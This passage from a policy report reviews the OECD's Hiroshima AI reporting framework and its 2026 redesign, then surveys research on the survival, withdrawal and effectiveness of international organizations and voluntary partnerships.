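The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports mostly describes common practices. OECD (2025) found that many organizations were using more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how models behave. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Watermarks and similar tools were still rare outside large firms. Companies that sell to other businesses tended to disclose information in contracts, where the public cannot see it.

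These findings depend on the quality of the reports. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of them and found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies often didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or other results. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model, so two reports may not be directly comparable. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the review still criticizes large developers.

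Some of the vagueness came from the form, because many questions asked whether a company did something but not how. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributes part of the wide variation to the form's lack of structure.

The best evidence that reporting changed anything comes from the companies, several of which told the OECD that writing the report had clarified responsibilities and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking to each other. This is a real benefit, though self-reported, and it does not depend on anyone else reading the reports. It is unclear how many people read them. Among the 110 people from the AI field who answered Bogen and colleagues' survey, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

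Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalize honest companies and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would score below one that keeps quiet, at least while nobody checks the answers. But without comparison, a company with excellent practices gains little by disclosing them. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies resist comparison because it would expose gaps. Verifying the reports would be the obvious way to protect honest companies, but the OECD has no mandate to do so.

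### Version 2.0: survival or dilution?

The OECD redesigned the form in 2026 to attract smaller firms. Model developers, application developers and organizations that only use AI now get questions suited to their role, and several questions combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. The new form also covers AI agents.

Smaller firms had good reasons to want the form changed. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often does not know how the developer trained it, and may not have staff to spare for a long questionnaire. In the first round, 18 of the 24 organizations that Bogen and colleagues reviewed had at least 250 employees. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI. A voluntary framework can fail if such difficulties discourage participation, and participants in the first round had asked for a simpler form.

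Structured answers are also easier to count. The OECD's first analysis used words such as "many" and "a small number", while its *Governing agentic AI* gives figures. It reports that 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy agents, 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks, and only eight look beyond the model to the tools, data and systems an agent can reach. Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, anticipated this advantage at the Paris summit. According to MLex, she doubted how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term, but saw value in "standardizing some of the questions to ask".

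Checkboxes are a concern because they are quick to tick and nobody checks whether the answers are true. A simpler form can also raise the number of reports while making each one less informative. Bogen and colleagues had proposed a separate "lite" version for organizations with limited capacity, "rather than lowering expectations for the main framework". The OECD instead gave every organization the same form, with different questions for different roles.

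The code's 11 actions are unchanged and the form still covers all seven areas, so this is not dilution in the strict sense, but the mix of participants has changed. Of the 19 newcomers, only Cohere competes to build large general-purpose models. The others include the Paris transport operator RATP, a legal research company and several small consultancies. Their reports may help customers but contain little about severe risks from frontier AI. The 40 percent growth in the total also obscures Amazon's absence.

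The easier form probably helped to bring in the small firms, although the French presidency's recruiting may have mattered as much. The change of form probably made little difference to the largest developers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had completed the old form, and Meta and xAI could easily afford the staff to complete either.

Mistral is the clearest example. It had publicly promised to complete the new form but had still not filed six months later, even though it has signed the EU's code of practice and should already have much of the material. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, cites a comparison by the French research centre CeSIA, which found that 80 percent of the form's questions touch on EU requirements and that 58 percent of those align at least partly. Almost half of the form should therefore take Mistral little work.

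These companies need a reason to report if effort is not what stops them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts or funding, much as US research funding will soon favour DNA suppliers that screen orders. So far, AI developers' only official reward for reporting is a place on the OECD's website, which the OECD stresses is not an endorsement.

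## What studies of many institutions find about survival and withdrawal

A single case such as the Hiroshima Process cannot show whether a larger secretariat or stricter checking would have kept more participants reporting, because regimes differ in many ways at once. Political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across hundreds of institutions, some of them two centuries old. Most of these are formal organizations that states created by treaty, so the results apply to voluntary commitments only indirectly.

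### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance that an institution still operating at the start of a year will end during that year. At a constant rate of 5 percent, 95 of 100 institutions survive the first year, about 90 survive the second, and about 60 are still operating after ten years, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60.

Studies often estimate a hazard ratio, which is the number by which a feature multiplies the yearly rate at which regimes end. A feature with a ratio of 0.5 would cut that rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the number of regimes lasting ten years would rise from 60 to 78 out of the 100.

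Treaty organizations die much less often than that. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tracked 532 of them from 1909 to 2014, and 136 died. That works out to 0.7 percent a year, so 93 of every 100 would survive a decade.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, gives a higher figure, with 218 of 561 organizations (39 percent) having died. Much of the difference comes from how she defines death. She includes organizations that merged with another or were replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations, and these make up almost half of the 218. Another 48 (22 percent) stopped doing anything. She counts an organization as dead after ten years without activity, even if nobody has formally closed it.

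The organizations that died lasted 23 years on average, and 22 percent of them died within ten years of their founding. The risk falls as organizations get older, but it also varies a lot with world events. About 5 percent of existing organizations died during the 1980s, compared with 18 percent during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Of the 47 organizations that existed just before the First World War, 16 died during the war or within a decade of its end. Those 16 included both of the security organizations but only two of the 19 technical ones.

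Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organizations with more members were less likely to die. Each additional member was associated with a hazard of death about 3 percent lower. But she counted members at the end of an organization's life, when a failing organization may already have lost some. She warns that the result could partly reflect how well an organization was working.

### Organizations that meet but achieve little

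In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to measure dormancy, which counts of dead organizations miss. She studied 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013, and classified each one every year as dead, alive, or a zombie. An organization was dead if the standard yearbook did not list it or described it as inactive. It was alive if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as economists would expect from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language. It was a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than expected.

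Across all the years, organizations were alive in about 52 percent of the observations, zombies in 38 percent and dead in 10 percent. Organizations could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding full meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and did not hold another until 2012.

Gray's zombie category includes more than dormant organizations, because an active one can still fail her trade test. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, never did much to free trade but became known for its peacekeeping. Trade can also fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control. Even allowing generously for such cases, a large share of the organizations that formally still exist are probably not doing what their members founded them to do.

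### Whether staff keep organizations alive

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) offers the most direct test of how institutionalization affects survival. It compares organizations with more than 50 permanent staff to those with fewer, using a sample of 150 that existed at some point between 1815 and 2014. Of these, 36 died, 16 were replaced by successors and nine became part of another organization.

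Organizations with large staffs had a yearly risk of death 77 to 90 percent lower than those without, depending on what else the model included. Only four large organizations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council (Comecon) and an intergovernmental bureau for computing. The first three ended after major upheavals in world politics. War between members, falling national incomes and the spread of democracy had no clear effect on survival.

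Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff might help by brokering compromises, finding new work for an organization whose original task is finished, or looking for money when a member stops paying. After the United States cut off funding to the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency's officials persuaded other governments to give more.

The staff data could exaggerate the result. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had failed. When historical sources gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, Debre and Dijkstra recorded the organization as small, so some failed organizations may count as small only because their records are poor. They also used staff numbers from an organization's last year in the data, when a failing organization might already have lost employees. They checked older yearbooks and found only two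 organizations that had shrunk, which is reassuring, though the yearbooks rely on what organizations reported about themselves.

The rules in the founding treaty seemed to matter less. Debre and Dijkstra expected organizations to adapt better if their treaties let members amend the terms or withdraw, but found no such effect. Only about a quarter of the organizations lacked explicit rules of this kind, so the sample offered little variation. The model also had about a dozen variables and only 36 deaths to fit, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

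They also measured how much power members had given an organization, such as the ability to settle disputes or enforce decisions. More powerful organizations were much less likely to be replaced by a successor, but not clearly less likely to die. Governments may avoid replacing an elaborate institution because it took so much work to negotiate, but that work is no reason to keep one they no longer want.

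Gray's results suggest that the quality of the staff matters as well as the number. She could not measure quality directly, so she judged how attractive each organization's city was by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for working there. Organizations in less attractive cities, which presumably struggled to recruit, were more likely to be zombies. Organizations whose officials had real authority to make or change policy were more likely to be alive.

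One of Gray's examples is CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organization, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively well off when the organization began, but Georgetown later became poorer and more violent, and a consultants' report found that the secretariat could no longer attract the best applicants. In her model, an organization in a city with Georgetown's level of hardship was about as likely to be a zombie as to be alive.

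*What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra reply that such shocks mostly kill organizations with small secretariats. Both could be right if staff make little difference in quiet times but help an organization through a crisis. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) finds that 21 major organizations have died since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones.

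### Why members leave, and whether others follow

Governments rarely leave treaty organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organizations. The rate has not risen recently. About 90 percent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and roughly half of the countries that withdrew have since returned.

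The figure for threats depends on what counts as a threat. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to leave regional organizations since 1945 and over 50 actual exits. If a tenth of those threats had led to exits, they would account for only about 12 of those exits. Either many governments left without a recorded threat, or the two teams counted differently.

Governments were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members or their relative power was declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to bargain for changes, which would explain why so many threats go unfulfilled and so many countries come back. In 2018, for instance, President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after winning lower costs for the United States.

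The effect of a change of government is less clear. Nationalist and populist governments have not been consistently more likely to withdraw, perhaps because many attack international organizations without leaving them. But new leaders have clearly driven some decisions. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan and returned under George W. Bush. It left again under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave for a third time at the end of 2026. It has also left and rejoined the Paris Agreement as presidents changed. These cases show that an election can reverse a commitment, but they all come from one unusually powerful country, so they don't show how often this happens.

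In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, only a handful of which are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to. Apart from UN bodies, most of the others are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes that lack a secretariat, state members or regular full meetings. Lightly organized bodies may therefore be easier to abandon. However, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the administration stayed in organizations where it had a lot of influence, such as the World Bank, and these tend to be the large ones.

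One exit does not usually set off others. The main exception is when a powerful country leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. They may have been following Britain's lead, or they may have left because they shared its complaints. The same doubt applies to the departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

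The banks left unusually fast by the standards of treaty organizations. No organization in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 data had more than five members announce their withdrawal in one year, compared with the 18 that left the banking alliance. A few small treaty organizations, however, lost a larger share of their members than the alliance's 12 percent.

### Whether departures kill an organization

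The 2024 study also tested whether a withdrawal made an organization more likely to die in the following year. The table converts its estimates into hazard ratios, and the last column applies each ratio to the average death rate of 0.7 percent.

| Who announced a withdrawal | Hazard ratio | Range consistent with the data | Implied yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 | 1.1 percent |
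| Each additional member | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 | 0.9 percent |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 | 3.7 percent |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals in general do not lead to an organization's death, but that a founder's exit can, because the organization loses leadership and legitimacy. The first conclusion is stronger than the data justify, since they are consistent with an ordinary withdrawal cutting the risk of death by more than half or multiplying it by six. Only about 7 percent of the organizations that died, roughly ten cases, had lost a member beforehand. The estimate for founders is more informative because even the low end of its range is an increase in risk, but it also depends on very few deaths.

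The study's most surprising claim is that organizations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The estimated hazard ratio is practically zero, which suggests that no organization in the data died the year after such an exit. But the study includes only 100 of these exits. At the average death rate, one would expect fewer than one death among 100 organizations in a year, with about an even chance of none. The researchers say that tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results, and they describe organizations that, after losing a powerful member, reformed or won it back. Those examples support the claim better than the estimate does.

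### Informal bodies and partnerships

Informal intergovernmental organizations, such as the G7, are closer to voluntary commitments. They hold regular meetings but have no founding treaty and usually no permanent secretariat. Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal compiled a dataset of these groups and found them "remarkably durable", as Debre and Dijkstra note. This is some evidence against the view that institutions survive because they have a large staff.

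Part of the explanation may be that informal groups are hard to end. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left them out of her data because members can formally dissolve an organization, but an arrangement without an organization ends only as its rules gradually stop affecting what states do. Members also have little reason to end a group that costs almost nothing to run. The AI summits may have continued for the same reason.

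Voluntary partnerships give a better idea of how often such arrangements become inactive. Governments, companies and campaign groups registered more than 300 partnerships for sustainable development at a 2002 UN summit in Johannesburg and in the years after it. Philipp Pattberg and his co-authors later looked for evidence of what these partnerships had done. About 38 percent showed no activity or no measurable output. Another 26 percent were active, but their work had little to do with their stated goals. Only around a third had produced something relevant.

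That is a poor record, particularly because the research covered only about the first decade. The lapse of the Seoul ministers' pledge on risk thresholds is consistent with it. A partnership could get attention by registering at a summit, and nobody removed it from the list if it then did nothing.

### Reporting, expulsion and verification

The best evidence for periodic reporting comes from human rights treaties. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied the reports that governments submit under the UN Convention against Torture. A committee of independent experts reads each report, questions the government's representatives in public and publishes its conclusions. Campaign groups can submit "shadow" reports. Creamer and Simmons found that torture became less widespread in countries that took part in this process repeatedly. They argue that the process gives people at home material they can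 use, citing press coverage and debates in national legislatures around the time of the reviews.

Governments that keep reporting may have been improving anyway. But the proposed explanation, that reporting works through the people who respond to it, is specific and would account for the weaker results of reporting elsewhere. If it is right, a report that nobody challenges should have little effect. Few officials read other countries' declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the OECD does not question companies about their Hiroshima reports.

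Companies that join the UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative that began in 2000, promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to publish a progress report every year. The Compact labels a company that misses its deadline "non-communicating", and expels it if it still does not report. It has removed thousands of companies this way.

Expulsion gives companies a reason to report, but it also makes the record look better than it is. If 20 of 100 members stop reporting and the Compact expels them, the share of members that report rises from 80 to 100 percent, even though the number of reports hasn't changed. Anyone tracking the regime therefore has to count members that leave as well as those that stop reporting. The Kyoto Protocol's perfect compliance record similarly leaves out Canada, which withdrew.

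The Compact also does not check whether the reports are true. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members and non-members among roughly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did better than non-members only on superficial measures of human rights and environmental performance, and did worse on the costly ones. The study adjusted for differences between companies that join and those that do not, but it could not assign membership at random. Its results resemble those for the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members published targets but lent much as other banks did.

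Verification is the predictor with the least evidence behind it, because none of the survival studies measures it separately. The closest measure is an organization's authority over its members, and the results on that conflict. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that governments are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement. Their 2024 article cites one team that found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority and another that found no relationship. Strict rules therefore do not seem to make many members leave, but authority is a poor stand-in for inspection, since a court can have great authority and no inspectors.

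### Commitment may come before design

States may give the most staff and the strongest powers to the agreements they already value. Those agreements would then last longer even if the staff did nothing to help. Suppose that states value 100 agreements highly and give 80 of them a large staff. They care little about another 100 and give only 20 of those a large staff. Over some period, 10 percent of the valued agreements and 50 percent of the others end, whatever their staffing. In that case, 18 of the 100 agreements with a large staff would end, compared with 42 of the 100 without one.

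| | Large staff | Small staff |
|---|---|---|
| Valued agreements | 80, of which 8 die | 20, of which 2 die |
| Other agreements | 20, of which 10 die | 80, of which 40 die |
| Total | 100, of which 18 die | 100, of which 42 die |

In this example, staff size has no effect on whether an agreement survives, but a researcher who could not see how much states valued each agreement would conclude that a large staff cut the death rate from 42 to 18 percent.

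Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that organizations might be strong because major powers invest in them, and claim only an association. Gray addresses this problem more directly. She argues that states would hardly rent a building and hire people for an organization they expected to fail, and that CARICOM's founders could not have known that Georgetown would decline. Her measure of staff quality therefore depends partly on unplanned events, which makes reverse causation less likely for that result. But a city's decline could also weaken an organization in other ways, such as by making ministers less willing to travel there.

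The bias could also run the other way. Gray notes a theory that states which find cooperation difficult should give secretariat officials more independence, to make up for the lack of trust. If they do, the organizations with the strongest secretariats would include some where cooperation is hardest, and a simple comparison would understate how much the secretariats help. Experiments such as the laboratory study of climate pledges avoid both problems but have other limits.

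Survival is also an imperfect measure of success. An organization may last because it asks so little of its members that nobody minds belonging (the problem of depth again), or because closing it would be more trouble than keeping it. Most of the other studies would count Gray's zombies as survivors.

The results are also hard to apply to new pledges with few staff because of how the samples were drawn. The main dataset includes only organizations with at least three member states, regular full meetings and a secretariat or headquarters, which excludes alliances of companies and series of summits. Debre and Dijkstra also group organizations that have no permanent staff with those that have as many as 49, so their study cannot show whether hiring the first few people makes a difference. The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to a test of that, and reporting under it rose only slowly after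 its three-person support unit opened.
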